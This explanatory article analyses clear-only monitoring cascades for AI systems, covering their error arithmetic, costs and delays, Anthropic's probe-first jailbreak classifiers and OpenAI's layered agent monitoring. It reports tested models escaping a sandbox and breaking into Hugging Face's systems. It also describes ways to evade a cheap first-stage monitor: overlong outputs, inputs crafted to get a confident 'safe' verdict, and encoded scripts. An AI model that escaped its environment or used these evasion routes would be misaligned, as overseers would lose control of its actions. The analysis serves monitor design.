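# AI monitoring cascades in which the cheap first stage can only clear an agent's output

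## What does it mean for a monitor to clear but not condemn?

A monitoring cascade checks an AI system's output with two or more monitors, each more expensive than the last. A monitor is a model, program or person that judges whether an output or action is harmful. The first stage is a cheap monitor that checks every output in scope. The reviewer, a stronger model or a person, checks only what the first stage passes on. Large AI companies already run such systems. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processors for language models, Anthropic screens all traffic with a very cheap classifier and sends flagged traffic to a stronger one. OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse of GPT-5 use a fast topic check, followed by a slower model that decides whether the user may see the response.

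A programmer asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent lists the branches on the team's shared server, picks the ones that match a pattern, and proposes a command to delete them. If a fast check passes the command, it runs. Otherwise, a slower check reviews the session and decides whether to block it. The slower check should block this command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the programmer may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The incident comes from Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a coding agent with roughly this kind of two-step check.

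The fast check in that product answers "yes" to block or "no" to allow, and the two answers carry very different weight. A "no" lets the action run. A "yes" blocks nothing and only starts the slower check. Three verbs keep these powers apart:

- To clear an output is to pass it as safe, with no further check before it takes effect.
- To condemn it is to give a final verdict that it is harmful, so that the system blocks it or acts on it.
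- To escalate it is to hand it to the reviewer without a verdict.

In a clear-only cascade, the first stage may clear an output or escalate it, but never condemn it. The program around the classifier imposes this limit, so the same classifier, giving the same answers, could be used in a system where a "yes" blocks the output outright.

### The measures, with small numbers

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 commands in a week and 10 of them are harmful. The first stage gives each command a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means more suspicion.

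- The threshold is the score at which the monitor's decision changes. Set it at 0.2, and the first stage clears everything below 0.2 and escalates the rest.
- The base rate is the share of all outputs that are harmful, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%.
- Recall is the share of harmful outputs that a monitor catches. If 9 of the 10 harmful commands score 0.2 or more, the first stage has a recall of 90% and a miss rate (also called the false-negative rate) of 10%.
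- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that a stage flags or a system blocks. If 99 of the 990 harmless commands score 0.2 or more, the first stage's is 10%.
- The escalation rate is the share of all outputs that go to the reviewer: 9 plus 99 out of 1,000, or 10.8%.

The first stage sorts 90% of harmful commands and 90% of harmless ones correctly, yet 99 of the 108 commands the reviewer reads are harmless. Harmful commands are so rare that the 10% of harmless commands sorted incorrectly outnumber them. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 might catch the tenth harmful command, but it would send the reviewer perhaps 250 harmless ones.

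If the reviewer then blocks 8 of the 9 harmful commands it sees and 2 of the 99 harmless ones, the whole cascade has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of about 0.2%, compared with 90% and 10% for its first stage. The two sets of figures differ widely, so a published figure means little unless the reader knows whether it describes one stage or the whole system.

### Only "safe" is final

A first stage can return more than a yes or a no, and sometimes it returns nothing. The table shows what a clear-only cascade does with the branch-deleting command in each case.

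| What the first stage returns | What happens to the command | Is that final? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | It runs with no further check | Yes |
| Unsafe | It goes to the reviewer, perhaps with the first stage's reason attached | No |
| Unsure | It goes to the reviewer | No |
| An unreadable answer, such as a paragraph where the program expects one word | It goes to the reviewer, perhaps after a retry | No |
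| Nothing before the time limit (timeout) | It goes to the reviewer, perhaps after a retry | No |
| Nothing, because the monitor crashed | It goes to the reviewer | No |

*HydroJEV* (Mu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published statement of this rule. It studies alarms in water distribution networks, where the cause may be a cyberattack, a physical fault such as a burst pipe, an unusual but legitimate operation, or a broken sensor. A fast model picks one of the four in about a second. The most serious mistake is to dismiss a real attack or fault as harmless, so the fast model's answer is accepted only when it is one of the two benign causes, legitimate operation or a broken sensor. In the version with a language model as reviewer, a hand-written set of rules must also give the same answer. If the fast model picks "cyberattack", the reviewer judges the case afresh. A failed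 call "is never benign and is always reviewed".

On fresh test sets from the original network, this screen cleared 35 to 38% of cases and escalated the rest. That escalation rate is high, but half of the test cases were real attacks or faults, so a screen that can only clear could correctly have cleared at most 50%.

It is easy to get the treatment of monitor failures wrong in code. Suppose one program calls the reviewer if the monitor returns "unsafe" and otherwise runs the command, while another runs the command if the monitor returns "safe" and otherwise calls the reviewer. The programs behave identically as long as the monitor returns one of those two answers. If it times out, the first program runs the command and the second calls the reviewer.

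Computer security settled on the second form long ago. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles for protecting information in computers, crediting the idea to a suggestion E. Glaser made in 1965. Under this principle, the mechanism denies access unless it finds grounds to grant it. Part of their argument is that a faulty mechanism of this kind tends to refuse people who should get in, and they notice quickly, whereas a faulty mechanism that looks for grounds to refuse tends to let people in, which can go unnoticed in normal use.

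Clearance is a permission, so the same argument applies. If a broken first stage escalates everything, the reviewer's queue fills up and somebody investigates, but if it clears everything, the operator sees no alarms, just as on a quiet day. A failure may also be deliberate. If unread output counted as safe, an agent could get past the monitor by producing an output too long for it to read.

A monitor's failure to complete a check is not evidence of harm either. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it may access, and a second agent reviews requests to cross those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the main agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. Anthropic's Claude Code has made the same distinction since version 2.1.225. Sometimes a separate safety filter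 refuses the request to check an action because of something earlier in the conversation. According to Anthropic's error reference for the product, the action still does not run, but the agent is told that nobody has judged it unsafe, and the refusal does not count towards the number of blocks that pauses automatic approval. In earlier versions the refusal did count, and the agent received the same message as for a genuine block.

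If the reviewer also fails, there is nobody left to escalate to, and the consistent choice is to hold the action. According to Anthropic's documentation of its permission modes, Claude Code denies an action when the server that checks actions gives no verdict. The drawback is that an outage in the checker also stops the agent's work, because the agent's turn ends after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

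Anthropic makes one exception. If the check on a helper agent's finished work is unavailable, the main agent still receives the helper's report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. Anthropic may have accepted this looser rule because a report changes nothing by itself and the main agent's own actions still go through the usual checks.

### Three ways to divide the authority

Write *s* for the first stage's score, and suppose the branch-deleting command scores 0.9.

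- Clear-only: clear if *s* is below a threshold *t*, otherwise escalate. The command goes to the reviewer, who finds that the programmer never mentioned the shared server and blocks it. Had the programmer named those very branches, the reviewer could have let the command run.
- Two-sided: clear if *s* is at or below a lower threshold *a*, condemn if it is at or above an upper threshold *b*, and escalate in between. With *b* at 0.8, the first stage blocks the command on the spot. This saves a review and gives the right result here. It would have blocked the command just as quickly if the programmer had asked for exactly that.
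- Condemn-only: condemn if *s* is at or above *b*, otherwise escalate. The first stage blocks the command again, but everything it does not block, down to a request to list the files in a folder, goes to the reviewer.

*StepShield* (2026), a study of monitoring for agents that go astray, uses a first stage that can either clear or condemn a step. Fixed text-matching rules decide the verdict on a step when their confidence score is at most 0.40 or at least 0.80. Only the steps in between, 25.8% of the test set, go to a language model. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, the first check on a model's reasoning likewise accepts an answer, rejects it, or triggers a second check that takes more compute.

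The deny rules in Claude Code are a condemn-only stage. They block any matching command in every permission mode, while a command that matches none moves on to the next step unapproved. Such a stage saves very few reviews when harm is rare. With 10 harmful commands in 1,000, even a perfect condemn-only stage would leave the reviewer 990 to read, whereas the imperfect clear-only stage in the earlier example left 108.

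Suppose next that the fast check wrongly scores the deletion 0.05. A clear-only stage and a two-sided stage would both let it run, and only a condemn-only stage would send it to the reviewer. So removing the power to condemn protects harmless outputs from the fast check's false alarms, but does not by itself stop any harmful ones. Any gain in safety has to come indirectly, from the freedom to make the fast check stricter.

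"Asymmetric verdict authority" is a fair description of the clear-only design, but it is not an established term. Papers usually call the design two-stage classification or a classifier cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which deals with monitoring Google's models, uses "cascading classifiers" and traces the idea to a 2001 object detector by Viola and Jones, in which a layer that took little compute quickly rejected most of the negative examples. The detector is best known for finding faces in photographs. Any stage could reject a patch of the image, but a patch counted as a face only after passing every stage. The clear-only design applies the same rule, with "harmful" in place of "face". These names don't specify which stages may condemn an output, and *StepShield* calls its two-sided design a cascade too. Readers therefore have to check what happens to an output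 that the first stage scores as plainly harmful to know which design a paper uses.

### Why the two errors differ

When the first stage of a clear-only cascade raises a false alarm, a harmless output goes to review. The review delays the output and the operator has to pay for the reviewer's time, but the reviewer usually clears it. In the example above, 97 of the 99 harmless commands that the first stage flagged later ran.

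In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a defence for Anthropic's models against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving out dangerous information. Because a flag at the first stage leads to a second look and not a refusal, they could set that stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data. About 10% of traffic then went to the second stage. Refusing all of it would have been unacceptable in a commercial product. The second stage had a much higher threshold and, when run alone, flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

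A wrong clearance is final in the sense that no later stage can correct it before the output takes effect. The one harmful command in ten that the first stage cleared never reached the second stage. A better second stage would not have helped, because the cascade's recall cannot exceed that of its first stage. After the command has run, an audit may find the mistake, and a colleague may still have a copy of the deleted branches.

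An attacker can also cause this error deliberately. An earlier study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used a cheap first stage to filter out prompts that were almost certainly safe. It performed well on a fixed set of test prompts, but none of the attackers who wrote those prompts had been targeting these particular classifiers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that if an attacker can get the weak model to classify a prompt as harmless with high confidence, the attacker doesn't need to get it past the strong model, which never receives it.

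## How much does a cheap first stage save?

Every output goes through the first stage and some go on to the reviewer, so the average cost of checking an output has two parts. Write *c*₁ for the cost of one first-stage check, *c*₂ for the cost of one review, and *e* for the escalation rate. The expected cost per output is then

*C* = *c*₁ + *e* · *c*₂

The escalation rate depends on the base rate *b*, the first stage's recall *R*₁ and its false-positive rate *F*₁. A share *b* of outputs is harmful, and the first stage escalates a share *R*₁ of those. The remaining 1 − *b* is harmless, and it escalates a share *F*₁ of those:

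*e* = *b* · *R*₁ + (1 − *b*) · *F*₁

For the coding agent with 1,000 commands a week, this gives 0.9% plus 9.9%, the same 10.8% as before. Suppose a fast check costs 0.1 cents and a review costs 2 cents. Reviewing every command would cost $20. The cascade would cost $1 for the fast checks and $2.16 for 108 reviews, a total of $3.16, about a sixth as much.

### When the first stage pays for itself

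The cascade beats reviewing everything when *c*₁ + *e* · *c*₂ is less than *c*₂. Dividing by *c*₂ and rearranging gives

1 − *e* > *c*₁ / *c*₂

The left side is the share of outputs that the first stage clears. So a first stage that costs 5% as much as the reviewer has to clear more than 5% of outputs to save money, and the one in the example clears 89%. The condition is harder to meet when the two stages are close in price or when the first stage escalates many outputs. The water-network screen described earlier cleared only 35 to 38% of cases. If its fast model had cost half as much as its reviewer, reviewing every alarm would have been cheaper.

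When harm is rare, the false-positive rate determines nearly all of the cost. A first stage that caught all ten harmful commands, with no extra false alarms, would raise the escalation rate from 10.8% to 10.9%. Halving the false alarms would cut the rate to about 5.9% and the week's bill to $2.17. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the escalation rate from harmless prompts only, because they assume harmful ones are a negligible part of real traffic.

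Higher recall usually costs money. In the example, lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 catches the tenth harmful command, but the reviewer has to read 260 commands instead of 108, and the bill rises by $3.04 to $6.20. Whether that is worth paying depends on whether the command would have wiped a company's code or only deleted a temporary file, and the formula doesn't account for damage. On cost alone, the best first stage would clear everything, which would cost $1 a week and catch no harmful commands. A buyer therefore needs to know the recall to judge a claimed saving.

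The formula also assumes that an escalated output costs as much to review as any other, but it may well cost more. A monitor that scores a conversation continuously has more chances to raise an alarm in a long conversation, and long conversations cost more to review.

### Anthropic's first cascade

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports enough figures to apply the formula to a real system. Anthropic's previous system used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Attackers got past both by telling the assistant to reply in riddles or code words, so that the answer looked innocent by itself. Anthropic first replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together. It handled these attacks better but took 50% more compute to run.

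To reduce the cost, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the second stage. It cost about a third as much to run and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 per exchange, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share the paper reports. Running the second stage on everything would cost about 2.3 times as much as the cascade.

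The reported saving is much larger, a factor of 5.4, because it is measured against the old exchange classifier. That classifier was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model, while the cascade's second stage was a version of the newer Haiku 4.5 and ran on more efficient software. The paper attributes a threefold reduction to the new second-stage classifier alone. Dividing 5.4 by 3 leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade itself, less than the 2.3 that the formula predicts.

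Rounding could explain the difference if the errors in several figures shift the result in the same direction. "3x" might be 2.5 rounded up, which would leave about 2.2 for the cascade, and a first stage costing 36% of the second instead of 33% would also give about 2.2. The pipeline changes could also explain it. If the threefold reduction includes software improvements that helped the second stage more than the first, the first stage would cost more, relative to the second, than its size suggests. Either way, the newer model and its software probably contributed at least as much as the cascade did, and Anthropic could have made that part of the saving without a cascade.

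Because the first stage accounted for 77% of the cost, Anthropic needed a cheaper first stage to save much more. Even if the first stage had escalated nothing, the cost would have fallen only from 0.43 to 0.33, so better accuracy alone could not have brought the system below about a third of the second stage's cost.

### Why an activation probe changes the sum

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, every layer of the model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations. An activation probe reuses the activations that the monitored model has already computed, whereas a separate classifier has to read the text again and compute its own. The simplest probe, called a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score.

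For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. Because *c*₁ is close to zero, the formula simplifies to *C* ≈ *e* · *c*₂. The break-even condition is also easy to meet, since a probe that clears even 1% of traffic saves money.

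Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested cheap first stages in 2025 on prompts about biological weapons. Their best probes performed between two separate classifiers whose running costs were 2% and 9% of the monitored model's. The cheaper of these probes cost about 0.1% as much to run as the monitored model. That figure is illustrative because Anthropic keeps the model's design secret. They then put various cheap first stages in front of a classifier as large as the monitored model. The two best were that probe and a copy of the model with only its last layer retrained. Both cut the cost more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy on a fixed test set.

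Only whoever runs a model can read the activations a probe uses, so a company that rents a model over the internet usually cannot add its own probe. Each new model also needs a new probe.

A free first stage can still be an expensive one to own if it raises many false alarms, because each of them buys a full run of the second stage. Two choices in training the newer probe bear directly on this:

- The probe's score is an average over a window of 16 tokens. Without the averaging, one odd token could make a whole harmless answer look dangerous. In live use a running average does the same job and needs only one stored number.
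- Training gives most weight to the tokens that the probe finds most suspicious. The training labels describe whole exchanges, although the harm may begin only halfway through, and a harmful and a harmless exchange may share the same innocent opening. Ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards 50%. The weighted version lets the probe treat the opening as harmless and punishes it heavily for a confident false alarm.

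On about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to attack Anthropic's models, the resulting probe let fewer attacks succeed than the cascade's old first stage did, and almost as few as the second stage. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A service used mainly by biologists might therefore escalate a larger share of its traffic than a general chatbot would, and pay more per exchange for the same protection.

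According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of papers from January 2026, Google DeepMind uses the same probe-first approach for Gemini, but its probe reads one middle layer while Anthropic's reads all layers.

### The system Anthropic ended up with

The final version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, works as follows:

1. The probe scores the exchange continuously while the model writes its answer.
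2. If the score stays below a threshold, the user gets the answer and no other classifier reads it.
3. If the score passes the threshold, a classifier made from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange and gives its own score.
4. The system adds the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the classifier's, and refuses if the result is too high.

The scores in the last step are logits, numbers on an open-ended scale where a positive value means "more likely harmful than not". Suppose the system refuses anything above zero. Anthropic's actual cut-off is different, since it tunes the cut-off to keep refusals rare. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the total is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7 and the answer goes through. If the probe gives 6 and the classifier still gives −4, the total is 1.5 and the system refuses. The probe cannot cause a refusal before the second stage has run, but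 a high enough probe score can outweigh a negative classifier score, which makes this arrangement looser than a pure clear-only cascade.

Combining the scores helps because the probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on attacks agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, and the pair stopped more attacks than either did alone. Reusing the probe's score takes no extra computation, since it already exists when the second stage runs.

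Anthropic tested the system throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, in which it processed live traffic alongside the system in use. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, which it would have refused if it had been in use. The table compares the four systems in the paper.

| System | Compute (previous generation = 100) | Share escalated | Share of real traffic refused |
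|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | No second stage | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | No second stage | 0.038% |
| Cascade without probes | 27.8 | About 10% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | About 5.5% | 0.050% |

The last system costs about an eighth as much as the cascade without probes. The formula predicts this almost exactly, since making the first stage free lowers the cost from 0.43 to 0.055, a factor of 7.9.

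It also uses over 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, which is the figure in the paper's abstract. A factor of about 18 comes from sending only 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The remaining factor, a little over 2, must come from the newer model and its software. That is again less than the threefold reduction the paper gives for them, so the "3" is more likely to be imprecise than the formula is. The exchange classifier also used the most compute of the four, so using it as the baseline makes the saving look somewhat larger. Compared with the previous generation, the reduction is about 29-fold.

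The added compute is now small in absolute terms. Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers, published in 2025, added 23% to the compute needed to serve the model. If the previous-generation system in the table added about the same, the new one adds roughly 0.8%. The new system refuses far less traffic than the original's published 0.38%, though slightly more than the cascade without probes. Paid attackers found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt in it than in the other three systems.

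A higher threshold for escalation would have saved more. On a fixed set of exchanges about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, a probe-first cascade outperformed the Haiku 4.5 classifier at a hundredth of its cost, which corresponds to escalating about 1% of exchanges. Anthropic escalates more than five times that share on live traffic. The paper does not explain the choice, but the cascade costs so little to run that Anthropic can afford a wide margin against new attacks.

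### OpenAI's layered monitoring

Monitoring agents can cost much more than screening chat. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for offensive hacking skills escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. In August, OpenAI paused some training and expanded its internal monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), activation classifiers now check every token a monitored model produces. They escalate possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each more sophisticated and expensive than the last. These examine the agent's tool use, any available reasoning and the full trajectory for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

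OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. Inference means running a model to produce output, which happens during some kinds of training as well as in use. OpenAI requires the monitoring for all reinforcement-learning training (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, a stronger model that was then unreleased, the requirement covers every use with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers and has not disclosed what share of its total compute it monitors. Without that share, the 20% can't be converted into a fraction of OpenAI's total compute.

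On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published the more detailed follow-up it had promised, *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. It lists four automated layers: activation probes (layer 0), a model-based reviewer (layer 1), an investigative agent (layer 2) and an automated investigation (layer 3). People respond after these layers.

The cost formula extends to any number of layers. Each layer's cost counts in proportion to the share of outputs that reach it. If *e*₀ is the share that layer 0 passes on, *e*₁ the share of those that layer 1 passes on, and so on, then

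*C* = *c*₀ + *e*₀ · *c*₁ + *e*₀ · *e*₁ · *c*₂ + *e*₀ · *e*₁ · *e*₂ · *c*₃

An invented example shows how such a system could reach 20%. Suppose producing an output costs 1 unit and the probes cost nothing.

| Layer | Share of outputs that reach it | Cost per output checked | Contribution to overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 1. Model-based reviewer | 20% | 0.5 | 10% |
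| 2. Investigative agent | 1% | 5 | 5% |
| 3. Automated investigation | 0.1% | 50 | 5% |

In this example, the last layer checks one output in a thousand but still uses a quarter of the monitoring budget. Whatever the true numbers are, nearly all of OpenAI's 20% must go to the later layers if its probes use as little compute as Anthropic's. Reducing the probes' compute further would save almost nothing, whereas fewer false alarms at layer 0 would reduce the compute used by every later layer.

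OpenAI's 20% and the rough 0.8% for Anthropic's chat classifiers come from different monitoring tasks, so the 25-fold gap doesn't measure the companies' relative efficiency. Anthropic's second stage reads one exchange about a narrow set of topics and returns a score. OpenAI's investigators may have to reconstruct what an agent did over a long session, and many of the sessions they monitor are tests of hacking ability, where harmless and harmful actions look much alike. OpenAI's first stage is therefore likely to escalate more often, and each review is likely to take more work.

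### Who has to wait

If an output cannot take effect until its check is complete, the average delay is calculated the same way as the average cost. Suppose the coding agent's fast check takes 0.1 seconds and a review takes 5 seconds. With 10.8% of commands escalated, the average wait is 0.1 + 0.108 × 5 = 0.64 seconds, but about 89% of commands wait 0.1 seconds and the rest wait 5.1 seconds.

An agent on a long task will almost certainly experience the longer delay at least once, though a chatbot user may never do so. If the agent issues 50 commands and each has a 10.8% chance of escalation, independent of the others, the chance that at least one goes to review is over 99%, and on average five or six would. The agent would then wait about 32 seconds in total for checks, compared with 250 seconds if every command went to the reviewer. If the reviewer is a person, each escalation can take minutes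 or hours, depending on the length of the queue.

A probe also removes most of the first-stage delay, because its score is ready at almost the same moment as each token. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that a separate classifier that checks answers runs at least one step behind the model. The difference matters less for prompts, because a small classifier can process the prompt at the same time as the main model and need not delay the first word of the answer.

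OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its internal monitoring flags concerning activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The agent can apparently keep working in the meantime, so even escalated work isn't delayed while it awaits review. But an agent that needs only seconds to delete or copy data could finish before anyone reads the alert.

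## How many harmful outputs get through?

A first stage that clears 90% of outputs leaves only 10% for the reviewer to check, but some of the outputs it clears may be harmful, and the reviewer misses a few more. The total number of harmful outputs that get through depends on how the errors of the two stages combine. Paul Viola and Michael Jones worked out the basic arithmetic in 2001 for their face detector.

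### A chain of stages that can only rule a face out

A face detector tests small square patches of a photograph at every position and size. Viola and Jones report in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* that a typical image has about 50,000 of these patches, and at most a few dozen contain a face. Running a thorough classifier on every patch would spend nearly all of the computation on patches without a face.

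*Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) describes a face detector that chains 38 classifiers. Later classifiers generally need more computation, and an image patch counts as a face only if it passes all 38. The first classifier checks whether the eyes are darker than the upper cheeks and whether they are darker than the bridge of the nose. This takes about 60 processor instructions, discards about half of the non-faces and keeps close to 100% of the faces. The full chain takes over 80,000 operations, but the average patch needs 270 instructions.

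Each stage has to keep nearly every face, however many non-faces it lets through. The training procedure enforces this as follows:

1. The designer sets two targets for each stage: the lowest acceptable detection rate (the share of faces it keeps, which is its recall) and the highest acceptable false-positive rate.
2. A learning algorithm called AdaBoost builds a classifier from simple brightness comparisons. It adds them one at a time and gives more weight to the examples that the earlier ones got wrong.
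3. The designer lowers the classifier's threshold until the stage keeps enough faces in a separate set of images. More non-faces now get through too.
4. If too many do, AdaBoost adds another comparison and the designer adjusts the threshold again.
5. Once the stage meets both targets, the chain built so far runs on images without faces. The patches it still mistakes for faces become the non-faces for training the next stage.

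AdaBoost gives equal weight to a missed face and a false alarm, and step 3 corrects this only after training. Viola and Jones also tried correcting it during training, by weighting a missed face several times more heavily than a false alarm. Applying the extra weight only at the start did little, because the first comparison absorbed all of it, so they spread it over every round. In a complete detector, this halved false alarms at a detection rate of 91%.

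### Why the rates multiply

A face must survive every stage, so the chain's detection rate is the product of the stages' detection rates, and its false-positive rate is likewise a product. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Robust Real-time Object Detection*, give the example of ten stages that each keep 99% of faces and 30% of non-faces:

- detection rate: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90, or 90%
- false-positive rate: 0.30¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006, or 0.0006%

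A stage that wrongly keeps 30% of non-faces would be useless alone, but ten such stages in sequence let through only six non-faces in a million. They also miss one face in ten, because the small losses at each stage compound.

Multiplying the stages' rates gives an exact result only if each rate is measured on the patches that reach that stage. Rates measured on all patches can be multiplied only if the stages' errors are unrelated, and they rarely are. The later stages of the face detector receive the patches that earlier stages wrongly passed, and at a given detection rate they raise more false alarms.

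As in a face-detection cascade, every extra stage that can clear an output lowers recall somewhat. Four stages that each keep 99% of the harmful outputs reaching them would together catch about 96%. Missing 10% of faces was respectable in 2001, when good detectors found between 85% and 95%, but the same miss rate would be hard to accept in a safeguard against biological weapons.

Early stages also limited how many faces the finished detector could find in tests. In *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, Viola and Jones (2001) ran the detector on 130 images containing 507 faces. It found 76.1% of the faces with 10 false detections and 91.4% with 50, out of 75 million patches. They adjusted this balance by changing the last stage's threshold. Lowering it found more faces only up to a point, because faces discarded by an earlier stage never reached the last one.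 To find more, they had to loosen or remove earlier stages.

### Both stages have to flag it

With only two stages, it is possible to say how good or bad the combination can be without knowing anything about how their errors are related. Let *R*₁ be the first stage's recall, as before, and let *R*₂ be the recall the reviewer would have if it checked every output. The cascade catches a harmful output only if both monitors would flag it, so its recall *R* lies between two limits:

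max(0, *R*₁ + *R*₂ − 1) ≤ *R* ≤ min(*R*₁, *R*₂)

The cascade catches a harmful output only if both the first stage and the reviewer flag it, so its recall can't be higher than either monitor's. Its recall is lowest when the two monitors miss different outputs, because their misses then add up. Suppose that, out of 100 harmful outputs, the first stage misses 2 and the reviewer would miss 5 if it saw them all. The cascade misses 7 if the two sets don't overlap, and 5 if the reviewer would also miss the 2 that the first stage misses. Its recall is therefore between 93% and 95%.

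If both monitors are good, the cascade's recall can vary only within a narrow range. But if each monitor has a recall of 80%, the cascade's recall can be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how much their misses overlap.

The overlap has the opposite effect in a system that blocks an output when either monitor flags it, because that system misses only what both monitors miss. The table shows how many of 100 harmful outputs each design catches when the first monitor misses 2 and the second would miss 5.

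| How the misses overlap | Clear-only cascade | Block if either monitor flags |
|---|---|---|
| No output in common | 93 | 100 |
| Unrelated | 93.1 | 99.9 |
| The first monitor's 2 are among the second's 5 | 95 | 98 |

Suppose an agent hides a deletion inside an encoded script that neither monitor can decode, and the first stage of a cascade clears the script. The reviewer would have cleared it too, so the first stage's mistake lets through nothing that reviewing every output would have stopped. In a system that blocks an output when either monitor flags it, the second monitor is meant to catch what the first misses, but it would miss this script as well.

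Medical researchers face the same choice when they combine two tests for a disease. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* gives the usual names: "believe the negative" for a rule that requires both tests to be positive, and "believe the positive" for a rule that requires only one. The formulas in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, which compares tests for a disease of sheep, show how the overlap enters:

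- both must flag: *R* = *R*₁*R*₂ + cov
- either may flag: *R* = 1 − [(1 − *R*₁)(1 − *R*₂) + cov]

"Cov", short for covariance, is positive when the monitors tend to catch and miss the same cases, and zero when their results are unrelated. A positive covariance raises recall in the first formula and lowers it by the same amount in the second. In the last row of the table it is 0.019, which raises the cascade's recall from 93.1% to 95% and lowers the other system's from 99.9% to 98%.

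### Shared misses are harmless, shared false alarms are not

A clear-only cascade flags a harmless output only if both stages flag it. If the first stage flags 10% of harmless outputs and the reviewer would flag 1%, the cascade flags about 0.1% when their false alarms are independent. If the first stage also flags every harmless output that the reviewer would flag, the cascade flags the full 1%. For given error rates, the ideal reviewer therefore misses the same harmful outputs as the first stage but wrongly flags different harmless ones.

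*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) states a matching rule for combining monitors: requiring both to flag helps when their false positives are unrelated, and accepting either flag helps when their misses are unrelated. The paper's experiment only weakly supports this claim. It combined a monitor that read a model's internal features with a hand-written rule for a small grammatical task, and requiring both to flag eliminated the false positives. But the hand-written rule produced no false positives on its own, so requiring its agreement would have eliminated them whether or not the monitors' errors were related.

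The same distinction applies to a warning in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which is about fast models that return a judgement without writing out any reasoning. The guide reports that when one of them, Jev, made its most confident mistakes in grading answers against a list of criteria, about 96% of verdicts from language models repeated the same wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were unrelated. It concludes that a cascade needs judges with complementary errors, since escalation does not help when both models make the same mistakes.

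That is too sweeping for a clear-only cascade. If the 96% carried over to safety monitoring, which nobody has shown, the reviewer would catch only 4 of every 100 harmful outputs that the first stage confidently cleared, so sending them all to review would gain very little. But the reviewer would also flag 96 of every 100 harmless outputs that the first stage confidently flagged, making the second look meant to protect harmless work nearly worthless.

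Shared misses are not a reason to choose a reviewer that resembles the first stage. If the first stage clears a harmful output that the reviewer would also have missed, the result is no worse than if the reviewer had checked it, but the harmful output still gets through. A different reviewer with higher recall might catch more harmful outputs, even if it shared fewer misses with the first stage.

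In other designs, it helps when two monitors miss different cases. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. They sent the cases with middling probe scores to a language model and averaged the two scores. For the same amount of computing, the combination outperformed either monitor alone, even with some language models that were worse than the probe. Averaging lets one monitor make up for the other's miss in a doubtful case, whereas in a clear-only cascade a miss by either stage lets the output through.

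They also measured how much a probe's recall improves with a looser threshold. When limited to flagging 1% of the low-stakes cases, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model caught 55%. The probe's recall was substantially higher at false-positive rates of 20 to 40%, which are sometimes acceptable when a flag only sends the case to the next stage.

Another way to raise the first stage's recall is to build it from two cheap monitors and clear an output only if both classify it as safe. If each has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and their errors are unrelated, the pair escalates 99% of harmful outputs and 19% of harmless ones. If the two monitors tend to miss the same harmful outputs, the pair escalates fewer than 99% of them, because the second monitor catches less of what the first one misses.

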